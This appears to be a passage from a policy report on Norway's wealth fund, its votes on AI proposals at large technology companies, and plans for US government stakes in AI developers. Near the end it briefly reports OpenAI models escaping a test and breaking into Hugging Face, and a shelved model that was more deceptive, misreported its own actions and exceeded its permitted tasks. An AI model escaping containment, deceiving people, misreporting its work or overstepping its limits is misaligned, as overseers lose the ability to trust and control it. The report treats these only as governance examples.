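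Support was lower when researchers asked people about their own money. Ditlev-Simonsen and Wenstøp (2016) found that 40% of their Norwegian respondents would choose ethical investment even if it reduced their own pension, 32% would not and 28% did not know. They suggested that this could indicate a generally positive attitude. That is possible, since 56% of those who gave an opinion favoured ethical investment, but this majority is much narrower than 73%. Willingness was higher among people who were more idealistic, more left-wing or better educated, and lower among those with higher incomes. So the "overlapping consensus" that the Graver committee looked for may cover which wrongs companies should avoid, but not what investors should pay to avoid involvement in them.

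*Oljefondet ut av våpenindustrien* (2019), a campaign report, argues that the fund should leave the arms industry, citing a February 2019 survey in which six in ten respondents did not think it was all right for the fund to invest in companies that make weapons and military equipment. Opinion may well have changed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the figure is a poor guide to how Norwegians will receive the Gjedrem commission's proposal on nuclear weapons.

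| Source | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norsk Folkehjelp, citing Respons Analyse | The fund earning a little less to help avoid human rights violations | 73% in favour |
| Ditlev-Simonsen and Wenstøp | Ethical investment that reduces their own pension | 40% yes, 32% no, 28% don't know |
| *Oljefondet ut av våpenindustrien* | The fund investing in makers of weapons and military equipment | 60% not comfortable with it |

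The three surveys asked what an investor should own, but not whether people trusted the fund or accepted Norges Bank's right to decide. People can want the fund to sell arms companies and still think the existing procedure was the right way to decide, or be happy with every share it owns without ever having heard of the procedure. To find out whether openness made people more accepting, pollsters would have to ask about a specific decision they disliked and compare those who had seen the reasons with those who had not.

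### Who can do something with the record

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox, who directs the Accountability Research Center at American University, examined a different weakness in the case for openness. He argued that publicity works through shame, but "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure". He therefore asked which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability.

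Fox calls transparency "opaque" if an institution releases information that does not reveal how it really behaves, and "clear" if the information is reliable and shows what it decided and achieved. He calls accountability "soft" if the institution only has to answer for its conduct, and "hard" if someone can also impose sanctions or make it put things right. Clear information can lead an institution to answer for its conduct, but sanctioning it requires a separate power. In another essay, *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox examines the old theory that sunlight is the best disinfectant and looks for the missing links between publication and accountability.

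By Fox's definitions, NBIM's count of its climate change meetings is fairly opaque because it does not show what NBIM asked for, while the Caterpillar recommendation was clear. When NBIM's chief governance officer answered NRK's questions about the fund's technology votes, the accountability was soft, because NRK could do no more than report an answer it found unconvincing.

Several forums can use a state investor's record, but few have any direct power over the investor:

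| Forum | How it can use the record | What it can impose on the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Questions the minister and compares decisions with the mandate | New rules, and in many countries the minister's removal |
| State auditors | Check whether the investor followed its own rules | Public criticism that parliament can act on |
| Journalists | Look for patterns and ask managers to explain them | Bad publicity |
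| Campaigners | Compare decisions with stated policy and propose changes | Bad publicity and pressure on politicians |
| Other investors | Copy votes and exclusions, or dispute the reasons | Very little |

Other investors may use a state investor's record more than anyone else, as the studies of advance publication suggest, but their response mostly affects the companies. They may withdraw support from a director whom NBIM opposes, but NBIM loses nothing if its reasoning was poor.

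Campaigners have tried to use publicity to win new rules. *Innspill fra norske sivilsamfunnsorganisasjoner til Gjedrem-utvalgets gjennomgang av det etiske rammeverket* (2025), a joint statement from Norwegian groups to the Gjedrem commission, treated the review as a chance to strengthen the guidelines. An international coalition's *Submission to Commission reviewing the Norwegian Government Pension Fund's Ethical Framework* credited the fund's "size, transparency and credibility" with spreading norms far beyond Norway. These groups rely on published decisions in their own work, so their praise for transparency is unsurprising. But they kept arguing within the official procedure even after parliament had suspended the exclusions they wanted, which suggests that they accept parliament's right to decide, although they may simply have seen no better way to influence it.

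Norway's fund is not accountable to the United States, but in 2025 a Republican senator suggested tariffs as punishment for one of its published exclusions. Publishing reasons can therefore expose a state investor to retaliation from people it does not answer to.

### Two readings of 2025

The published reasons for excluding Caterpillar were about as detailed as any state investor has given, and parliament suspended further exclusions within ten weeks. One reading is that openness failed, since the reasons reassured neither the State Department nor Norway's own finance minister.

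This episode is a weaker test of the theory than it seems, because the theory is about whether the Norwegian public accepts a decision, not whether the State Department does. In Norway, many critics thought the fund was selling too little, and parliament left the Caterpillar exclusion in place. The government was mainly afraid of future cases. The episode shows that published reasons could not protect the procedure from a powerful foreign government and a worried minister, but not that ordinary Norwegians rejected the decision or would have been calmer without an explanation.

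The other reading is that openness worked because it let elected politicians decide. The Council applied rules that parliament had approved, and politicians could see from its published argument what those rules might mean for larger companies before the fund sold any of them. On this view, a dispute that reaches parliament is a success for accountability.

This is largely true, but the process was less orderly than it suggests. Parliament voted only 12 days after Stoltenberg called for a review, and by then American politicians had already threatened Norway. It suspended the procedure before asking a commission to study it. The public reasons helped politicians anticipate the problem, but they did not ensure that parliament would consider it carefully.

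Published reasons may also leave out part of what led to a decision. *Er Oljefondet et politisk verktøy* (2025), by the Norwegian think tank Civita, examined whether politics had influenced the fund's sales of companies linked to Israel. It found no basis for claiming that politicians had put direct pressure on Norges Bank, but Civita thought it obvious that events in Gaza had affected the bank, as they had everyone else. The published reasons can still be honest. The Council reopened the Caterpillar case because deliveries of bulldozers had resumed, which was a real change in the facts. But a reader can check whether the argument holds together and still not know how much public feeling affected officials' urgency.

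The second reading is the more convincing account of what openness did in 2025, but it concerns accountability. It does not support the claim that openness makes people accept decisions they dislike. Parliament can use a published argument to overrule a body because it finds the argument's consequences unacceptable.

### Acceptance of a body nobody can remove

If openness does win public acceptance, it may do so for an institution that has not earned it. Suppose a central bank manages a country's shares, and neither voters nor parliament can dismiss its board or change its mandate. Each year it publishes thoughtful reasons for its decisions. Commentators praise its openness, and citizens come to feel that the bank is accountable, even though they can do nothing if it decides badly. The disclosure has made the bank more secure by giving people a reason to stop asking who controls it.

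De Fine Licht found that people's sense of openness depended largely on cues, so there is a realistic danger that a body could gain acceptance from a reputation for transparency that its conduct does not justify. In the school experiments, giving reasons after a closed decision also improved acceptance, and this effect did not depend on participants being able to change the result.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that secrecy would not make such a body easier to remove. A fund with high returns may be popular whether or not it explains its decisions, and published reasons at least give critics evidence for demanding more control over it. Disclosure also puts the body at risk because it can reveal bad decisions. In Norway, the published argument against Caterpillar helped persuade parliament to take power from both the Council and the bank.

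That reply works for Norway because parliament already had the power to change the rules. It is much less convincing where no elected body has that power, because critics may have excellent evidence but nobody to take it to. It also assumes that the investor cannot choose what to disclose, whereas Norges Bank could under the Gjedrem commission's proposal.

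## What is known about how governments use their shares in AI companies?

NBIM has published the most detailed record of a government using its shares in AI companies. At five shareholder meetings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft between late 2024 and mid-2026, it supported four of 16 shareholder proposals related to AI. None of the 16 specifically concerned how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities or keeps control of them. State funds that invest in private AI developers can disclose much less, because those companies hold no public shareholder votes. The US government owns nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel and has discussed taking 5% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, apparently without reaching a deal.

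### What NBIM expects of companies that build AI

In August 2023, NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its chief governance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, published the fund's view of AI in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. NBIM holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It wants companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to give auditors or regulators enough information to verify this. It also wants independent checks, regular audits, and additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks. It places a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems.

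NBIM supports regulation of AI alongside pressure from shareholders. As an investor in thousands of companies, it expects to benefit from comprehensive rules on AI, including clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable for harm. It encourages AI companies to work openly with regulators.

These expectations are more useful in a conversation with a board than as a public test of NBIM's own conduct. NBIM's view on AI sets no numerical limit like the one on how many boards a director may sit on. It also doesn't specify what counts as a particularly severe risk, which additional controls a company needs or how often those controls should be audited, so a critic will struggle to prove that NBIM hasn't followed it.

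A year later Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies still needed to build a lot more competence, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). She was talking about companies in general, not AI developers in particular.

### Sixteen votes and three reasons

The table shows eight of the 16 votes. The board opposed every one of these proposals. NBIM's records don't include results, so the last column relies on other sources, which cover only some of the votes.

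| Meeting | Proposal | NBIM's vote | NBIM's reason | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For | Company should disclose more | Not covered |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where it gets its AI data | Against | No significant gaps | Not covered |
| Amazon, 2025 | Outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | Against | No significant gaps | Failed, with support in the low teens at most |
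| Amazon, 2025 | Report on unethical use of outside data to develop AI | Against | No significant gaps | Failed, with support in the low teens at most |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | For | Company should disclose more | Failed, with about 27% support |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on risks to customers' data, including from government use | For | Company should disclose more | Investors expected it to fail |
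| Alphabet, June 2026 | Adding AI risk to the audit committee's charter | Against | No significant gaps | Not covered |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | Company should disclose more | Not covered |

NBIM opposed the proposal on AI data at Microsoft and similar ones at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. It also opposed all five proposals about the effects of AI and data centres on energy, climate or water, including the only AI-related item in its record of Amazon's 2026 meeting. It was more sympathetic to proposals about misinformation and privacy.

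NBIM gave a reason for each of the 16 votes, although its own rule did not require one for the 12 on which it agreed with the board. But it used only three stock paragraphs, none of which contains a fact about the company concerned. The four votes in favour share a paragraph explaining when NBIM supports calls for more disclosure. Eleven of the 12 votes against share another, which applies when the company "does not appear to have significant gaps" in managing or reporting a risk. The other vote against, on using AI to find and produce oil and gas, has a paragraph for proposals that do not address a material risk.

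This makes NBIM's vote on Alphabet's audit committee especially hard to assess. NBIM opposed a proposal to add AI risk to the committee's duties, three years after declaring boards accountable for AI. The two positions are compatible if Alphabet's board already oversees AI well in some other way. NBIM may have investigated this and been satisfied, but it mentioned no such oversight in the reason it gave for its vote. It gave the same reason in 2025 for opposing the outside assessment of Amazon's board.

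NBIM can also hold boards accountable more strongly by opposing directors. It opposed two at these five meetings, for reasons unrelated to AI. It voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft because he is both chair and chief executive, and withheld support from John Elkann at Meta because of doubts that he had enough time for the job. It supported every director at Alphabet and Amazon.

### Government customers and human rights

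According to Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, more than 40 investors backed the proposal on customers' data at Alphabet. The proposal was for a report on whether weak oversight could let governments use Google's products for "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting". The investors cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its tools and would step in if it found misuse.

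Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures provided "meaningful transparency". The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser, urged shareholders to reject the proposal because they thought it singled out Israel.

NBIM announced its support before the vote. A director at Zevin Asset Management, which led the coalition, said this showed that the concern went beyond a handful of investors. But NBIM's published reason is its standard paragraph on disclosure, which does not mention governments, surveillance or Israel, so readers cannot tell whether NBIM shared the coalition's fears or only wanted better reporting. The answer matters particularly to Norwegians because, with exclusions suspended, a vote is one of the few public steps NBIM can still take.

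NBIM's other votes on human rights at technology companies are difficult to reconcile from outside. In December 2024 it supported a report on Microsoft's operations in countries with serious human rights problems. A year later it opposed a proposal that Microsoft assess its human rights due diligence, its checks on whether its business contributes to abuses. According to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, shareholders had filed that proposal after reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance. In 2026 NBIM backed proposals on human rights due diligence at Meta and at Palantir, a data analysis company. A Bloomberg report republished by ThePrint described NBIM's support for all three shareholder proposals at Palantir as exceptional.

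The proposals were not identical, and Microsoft may have been reporting more than Meta or Palantir, which would be a good reason to treat the companies differently. But NBIM gave the same kind of general reason for Meta and Palantir and did not identify what either company had failed to disclose, so outsiders have nothing specific to compare with Microsoft's reports.

### Why founders can ignore the result

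The founders of Meta and Alphabet own a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 13 of them, each with ten votes, while the other 87 have one vote each. The founder has 130 votes to everyone else's 87, and can defeat any ordinary resolution while owning only 13% of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), a newsletter for large investors. The proposal on AI chatbots, which NBIM supported, got about 27% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, roughly 70% of the other votes were in favour, so most of Meta's outside shareholders probably supported the proposal even though it failed.

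That figure is an estimate because the total is not broken down by share class. NBIM supported a separate proposal asking Meta to publish its results by class, which would show how outside shareholders voted. It also supported proposals at both Meta and Alphabet to give every share one vote. The founders can defeat these proposals too, so outside shareholders are unlikely to gain equal voting rights this way.

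NBIM is more lenient with founders when it votes on directors. It supported Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chair and chief executive of Meta, but opposed Satya Nadella for holding the same two jobs at Microsoft. Its guidelines allow it to support a founder who combines the roles for "a limited period" if the board has taken steps to manage conflicts of interest. That exception probably explains the difference, although Zuckerberg has run Meta for more than 20 years.

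AI proposals also fail at companies where no founder has control through extra votes, such as IBM and Apple. A proposal on AI bias at IBM got 2.4% support in April 2026. An AI proposal at Apple got 37.5% in 2024, according to Nordea's *Responsible Investments Report 2024*. That is more than the 27% at Meta, which Universal Asset Owners called the strongest result yet for an AI proposal. Other reasons they fail are that proposals vary in quality and many large investors side with management.

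Support looks higher if the count includes only independent shareholders. On that basis, eight of the 18 AI proposals voted on in the 2025 season got over 20%, and five of those got over 30%, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship In Motion* (2026). Majority Action campaigns for investors to take a tougher line on AI, so it has an interest in showing that support is substantial.

Most shareholder proposals at American companies are only requests, so a board can refuse to act even on one that passes. Shareholders also vote only on proposals that reach the ballot. In 2026, Amazon filed seven notices that it meant to exclude a proposal, down from 12 the year before, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). NBIM's voting record therefore depends partly on which proposals other people chose to file and which ones companies allowed onto the ballot.

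### State funds in private AI developers

Gulf and Singaporean state funds have bought shares in privately held AI developers. For example, Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined a September 2025 funding round at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A list of investors in a funding round does not show how much power each one has. A private company negotiates terms with its investors, and the contracts usually stay confidential. The shares may carry full votes, reduced votes or none. A large investor may also get a board seat, the right to send an observer, or regular information that other shareholders do not receive. Two funds that invest the same amount could therefore have very different influence. The Santiago Principles do not make these terms public, because their guidance on disclosing votes covers only listed companies.

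Commercial deals can also be mistaken for ownership. Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala signed an agreement with OpenAI and the consulting firm Inception42 to use AI for analysing investments and assessing risks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Using OpenAI's technology under this agreement gives Mubadala no votes at the company.

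Even a confirmed shareholding would not show that a fund had influenced a developer's safety decisions, since the fund may want only a good return. To show influence, an outsider would need to know what rights the shares carry and have evidence that the fund used them, such as a vote, the appointment of a director or a request to managers.

### The American government's existing stakes

The US government's best-known technology stake is in Intel, a chipmaker, not in a company that develops leading AI models. The government has promised to support Intel's board in most votes, so outsiders would learn little from its voting record except on matters where it is free to vote against the board.

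The veto that comes with the golden share in U.S. Steel can be effective even if the government never uses it. Managers who expect the government to block a plant closure may drop the idea before they formally propose it, and a list of vetoes would not include such cases. For a full account, the government would also have to publish the objections it raised in private.

The Pentagon's stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, has even less to do with AI safety. These deals matter mainly as precedents that show which terms the government has been willing to accept. If an AI developer gave the government shares on Intel's terms, it would gain a large shareholder that had promised to side with management. A golden share could instead let the government block particular decisions, perhaps including the release of a new model if the terms covered it.

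### The proposal for a 5% stake in OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American a stake in the growth of AI. In June the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had discussed taking stakes in AI companies. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* cites a CNBC source who said the talks with OpenAI went back to 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea.

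The Financial Times reported in early July that OpenAI would give the US government 5% of its shares under the proposal. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026). Altman and his colleagues suggested that other leading American AI companies could each contribute 5%. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI proposes a 5% stake to the US Government* names Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta among them, but it was unclear whether any would agree.

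The 5% stake that OpenAI may offer the US government would probably go into a dedicated public fund and not directly to officials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. The proposed fund was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Congress would probably have to approve the plan, according to NDTV's *OpenAI May Offer 5% Stake To US Government Under New Proposal*.

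Nobody has said publicly whether the fund's 5% stake in OpenAI would carry votes. Without votes, the fund could pay dividends but would have no say in how OpenAI handles risk. A 5% stake would rarely decide a vote, but somebody would still have to choose how to cast it. A fund run by independent trustees would probably choose very differently from one that takes instructions from the White House.

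The usual argument for the plan is also about money, not control. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, said that AI companies rely on public data, research and infrastructure, so the public should share in their profits. The government could do this without owning shares. Anthropic, for example, has proposed a "digital dividend", in which the government would tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to Americans.

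The US government already had considerable power over OpenAI and Anthropic without owning shares in either. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6 after the Trump administration asked it to. Around the same time, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most advanced models, and relented after the company assured it that fixes were in place.

If the government held a stake in OpenAI and the company delayed another model at officials' request, the public would not know whether those officials had acted as regulators or as shareholders, and therefore which rules they should have followed. The government would also face the conflict of interest it has at Intel, since a delay could reduce the value of its shares.

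The talks were still at an early stage in July, and the government had neither confirmed nor denied the reports. The talks do not appear to have produced an agreement by early December.

### What stock market listings change

A listed developer normally has to hold public annual meetings, where investors that publish their votes must take a position on whatever is on the ballot. Two leading American developers now trade on the stock market. Elon Musk's xAI is part of SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and SpaceX listed in June 2026. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising more than $107 billion from the listing and a private share sale combined, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet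 Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026).

By the end of June, NBIM already held 0.05% of SpaceX's shares but only 0.01% of the votes, according to the August edition of Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). At Nvidia, it had 1.28% of both. NBIM publishes its shareholding and voting percentages side by side, so readers can at least see how little its vote at SpaceX will count.

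NBIM may well buy Anthropic shares too, because its benchmark is a broad market index. Funds that track indices could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If NBIM owns shares when Anthropic holds its first annual meeting as a listed company, anyone will be able to read how NBIM votes.

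Those votes will have very little formal power. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company but jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Together they can defeat an ordinary resolution even if every other shareholder supports it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors who buy Anthropic's shares on the market, including state funds, cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

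NBIM also has an indirect interest in Anthropic through Amazon and Google, each of which held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. NBIM votes at Amazon and at Google's parent, Alphabet, so it could support a proposal for either company to explain how it uses its influence over Anthropic. No such proposal was on the ballot at Amazon in 2025 or 2026, or at Alphabet in 2026.

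## Could published votes and reasons make AI safety decisions by a state owner legitimate?

Published votes would do little to make a state owner's AI safety decisions legitimate, because shareholders rarely vote on those decisions. Published reasons could do more, but only if they covered private instructions to a company's board and if someone outside the investor could check them. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan so far for government ownership of AI companies. It would require the government to publish its votes but not its reasons.

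### Half of every large AI company

GovInfo's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records the bill as S. 4825, introduced on 18 June. Sanders's office published an unnumbered copy of the text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Under that text, any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI would pay a one-time tax in shares. The tax would apply to data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as large AI models.

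Each company would have to issue new shares until the government held 50%. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones for the government, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The existing owners would keep all their shares but own only half of the company. If the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would owe the government an equal number.

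The government would receive half of each class of shares, including any class with extra votes, so founders could lose control. The bill would force Meta, for example, to separate its AI business within 90 days. If the new AI company kept Meta's share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 61% to 30.5%, and the government would hold 50%.

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would hold the votes. The president would appoint its seven commissioners with the Senate's consent. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one seat each for labour, the management of public funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five years, could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years after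 leaving.

The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write every list from which the president chooses commissioners. For five of the seven seats, they would only have to consult a committee's chair and its senior minority member. The text therefore gives the minority party less influence than Sanders's office suggests when it calls the lists bipartisan. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection may not survive if the Supreme Court abandons its precedent on independent agencies.

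The commission would have to use the shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. These representatives would pursue the same goals even when this harmed the company, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

### What the commission would have to publish

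At least once a quarter, the commission would publish how it voted on every matter at every company. At least once a year, it would publish a report on the "significant positions taken and actions directed" by commissioners on company boards. The report could omit anything the law forbids the commission to disclose, and any material non-public information, meaning facts that investors do not yet know and that could affect the share price. Both disclosures would have to be machine-readable, so anyone could sort through the votes with a computer.

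This would be a real advance at private companies, where the Santiago Principles ask for no disclosure of votes.

But the commission would not have to give reasons, publish votes before a meeting, or publish a voting policy. NBIM does all three, although it gives reasons only for some votes. Without reasons, the public could not tell whether a vote against a director was about an unsafe model, job losses or a data centre's water use. The five goals can also conflict. Delaying a risky model might improve public safety but hurt the company's solvency, and the bill does not rank the two.

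The yearly report would describe the work of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the reporting clause therefore covers nobody. The drafters probably meant the representatives whom the commission sends to the boards, who have the most direct influence over safety. Congress could correct this with a few words, but until it does, the clause doesn't cover them.

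The bill's promoters seem to have thought little about disclosure. Their four-page summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, does not mention the transparency clause. They promise a commissioner with expertise in AI safety, but the bill would accept someone whose experience was in developing or deploying AI.

### The argument over the bill

Sanders presents the bill as a way to control AI as well as to share its profits. He said that public voting shares would give Americans "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He also told reporters that the commissioners' decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign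 Wealth Fund*, lists Norway among the places that already share national wealth this way.

Sanders is right that the public has little say in a company whose founder controls the votes. Under his bill, senators could question nominees before confirming them, and anyone could read how the commission voted. But the bill does not require commissioners to explain their decisions to anyone once they take office. In Bovens's terms, it creates a powerful actor but does not reliably provide a forum to which that actor must answer. Congress could summon commissioners under its ordinary powers, but it would have to find out about the decision first. The bill also prevents people from suing because they think a representative pursued the five goals badly.

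The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, expects the representatives to pursue political agendas. It thinks other directors might change their votes out of fear of retaliation, and companies might start choosing suppliers for their connections to the White House. It also worries about one owner having representatives on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals.

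That objection raises a particular problem for safety decisions that neither side has discussed. An investor that publishes its reasons faces pressure to treat similar cases alike. Suppose the commission delayed an OpenAI model because the model had ignored limits on what it was allowed to do, and a month later found the same fault in an Anthropic model. To be consistent, the commission would have to delay that model too. But release dates are important to competition between the two companies, so a court might see matching delays as coordination. A regulator that applies one safety rule to every developer avoids this problem. Congress could exempt safety decisions from the ban, though companies might then welcome a common owner that spared them from racing each other.

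The bill is unlikely to become law. Roll Call thought so because Republicans controlled Congress, and *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, a report from the news agency AFP carried by TAG24, gave it "virtually no chance". In August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed no sponsor besides Sanders and no progress since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Sanders told the Associated Press that he would campaign on the issue. His ideas about disclosure may therefore matter more as a starting point for later bills, including any that follow from the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI.

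### From a small stake to half the company

No government has applied Norway's disclosure methods to an AI developer it controls, so any claim about how well they would work there is an inference. The most obvious reason for doubt is the size of the stake. NBIM typically owns 1% or 2% of a large company. TAG24 reports that critics of the Sanders bill contrast its 50% stake with the Norwegian fund's limit of 10% in any public company.

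When NBIM announces a vote early, it adds perhaps 2.8 percentage points to the opposition. If a government that owned half the shares did the same, it would almost be announcing the result. Half the shares can be a majority of the votes cast, because some shareholders never vote. If the holders of 80% of the other shares voted, the government would have 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%.

When NBIM publishes its votes early, other shareholders can use the information in their own decisions. Early publication by a half-owner would only tell people sooner about a decision they could not change. A regulator also gives early notice when it publishes a draft rule, but it has a duty to consider comments, which the half-owner would not have.

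When persuasion failed, Norway's fund could sell its shares, and the Council on Ethics' recommendations explained why it should, but Roll Call reports that Sanders's fund could not sell. If the government's representatives objected to a dangerous release but failed to stop it, the government would still own half the company. If even a small shareholder can be complicit in a company's wrongs, as the Graver committee thought, a half-owner would find it harder to deny complicity, so its representatives would have a strong reason to want their objections on the record.

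A 5% stake in OpenAI would be closer to NBIM's position, since the government would need support from other investors. But a small shareholder in a private company has few other investors to persuade, and it can talk to them without publishing anything.

### Where safety decisions happen

An AI developer's managers decide when to train a model, which tests to run and whether to release it. They may take the hardest decisions to the board. Shareholders usually vote once a year on directors, pay and any proposals on the ballot.

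OpenAI's response to a security failure in 2026 shows how little of a state owner's influence on safety decisions a voting record would capture. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its models. A government that owned half of OpenAI would surely have had a view on how long the pause should last. It could have expressed that view through a director or in a phone call, and a complete voting record would have included neither.

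NBIM's private meetings leave a similar gap, but a company can refuse NBIM's requests more easily than those of a government that owns half of it. Such a government may not even need to ask. If managers know it wants a model released before an election or a trade summit, they may release it without being told to.

### Secret evidence and fast decisions

The Council on Ethics based its case against Caterpillar mostly on a court's opinion, United Nations figures and the company's own letters, and it could publish nearly all of this. But the evidence about an unreleased AI model comes almost entirely from the developer's own tests. Some of it, such as a transcript showing step by step how a model broke into a network, could help criminals. Other results are sensitive only because competitors or investors would like to know them.

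The Sanders bill's exception for material non-public information covers the second kind. A fault serious enough to stop a company from releasing its main product would almost certainly affect the company's value, so the exception would apply to many of the most important decisions. It need not apply for long, because the commission could report what its representatives had argued once the company announced a delay. But the test results behind the delay might stay private for years.

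Governments need not keep every test result secret. OpenAI published alignment evaluations, which test whether a model follows its instructions and limits, and reported that its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company can publish a comparison like that to promote a model, a state owner can usually publish a similar one to explain why it opposed the next model.

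Speed is another problem. The Council handled Caterpillar quickly by its own standards, but 89 days passed between the company's confirmation of a new bulldozer order and the announcement of its exclusion. OpenAI shelved one version of Astra and released the next 50 days later. Under the Sanders bill, the public might not see a vote for three months, or a report on the boards for a year. By then, the model could be out of date.

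A lack of agreed standards may be harder to fix than secrecy or speed. The Council could apply norms on human rights and the environment that many countries had already accepted. There is much less agreement about how often an AI system may exceed its instructions before a company should withhold it, so a state owner that gives reasons would have to write some of the rules it applies.

### An owner with several other jobs

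The US government regulates AI companies and buys their products, whereas Norway's government neither regulates Caterpillar nor depends on its bulldozers. Under any plan for public ownership, the US government would also earn money from AI companies. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that partial ownership could make a government slower to investigate an AI company, hold it liable for harm or challenge its market power.

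OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so a half stake would have been worth $625 billion. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 2%, the government would lose $12.5 billion on paper. The Sanders bill would also pay out about 5% of the fund's value each year, which his office puts at more than $1,000 for every American. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, though many AI companies make no profit. The payments would give voters a personal interest in models coming out on time. This might make them think harder about the cost of caution, but it might also make an unsafe release popular.

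If the government owned half of OpenAI, a request to delay a model could come from a security agency, a department that was a customer, or the commission. A published reason would help only if it identified who made the request and under what power. Otherwise, the commission could describe a security agency's demand as an investor's opinion and avoid the procedure a regulator must follow.

Kalash would solve this by making the state a passive owner. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with limited voting rights or none. Any directors it appointed would have a purely financial mandate, and independent regulators and courts would enforce safety rules that applied to every company. Sanders takes nearly the opposite view and wants the public to use its votes to stop harmful decisions.

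Kalash's approach is better for ordinary safety rules. A regulator must already give reasons, take public comment and face possible court review, so a government that regulates does not have to recreate those protections for decisions it makes as a shareholder. The best argument for Sanders's approach is speed, since a legislature may take years to pass a safety law, while a director can object to a release at the next board meeting. This is a good reason to let a state owner act in an emergency, but a much weaker reason to let it settle permanent safety policy in private.

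### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its own actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

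The public learned most of this from newspapers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that The Wall Street Journal did not say which ones. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* relied on a report in The New York Times.

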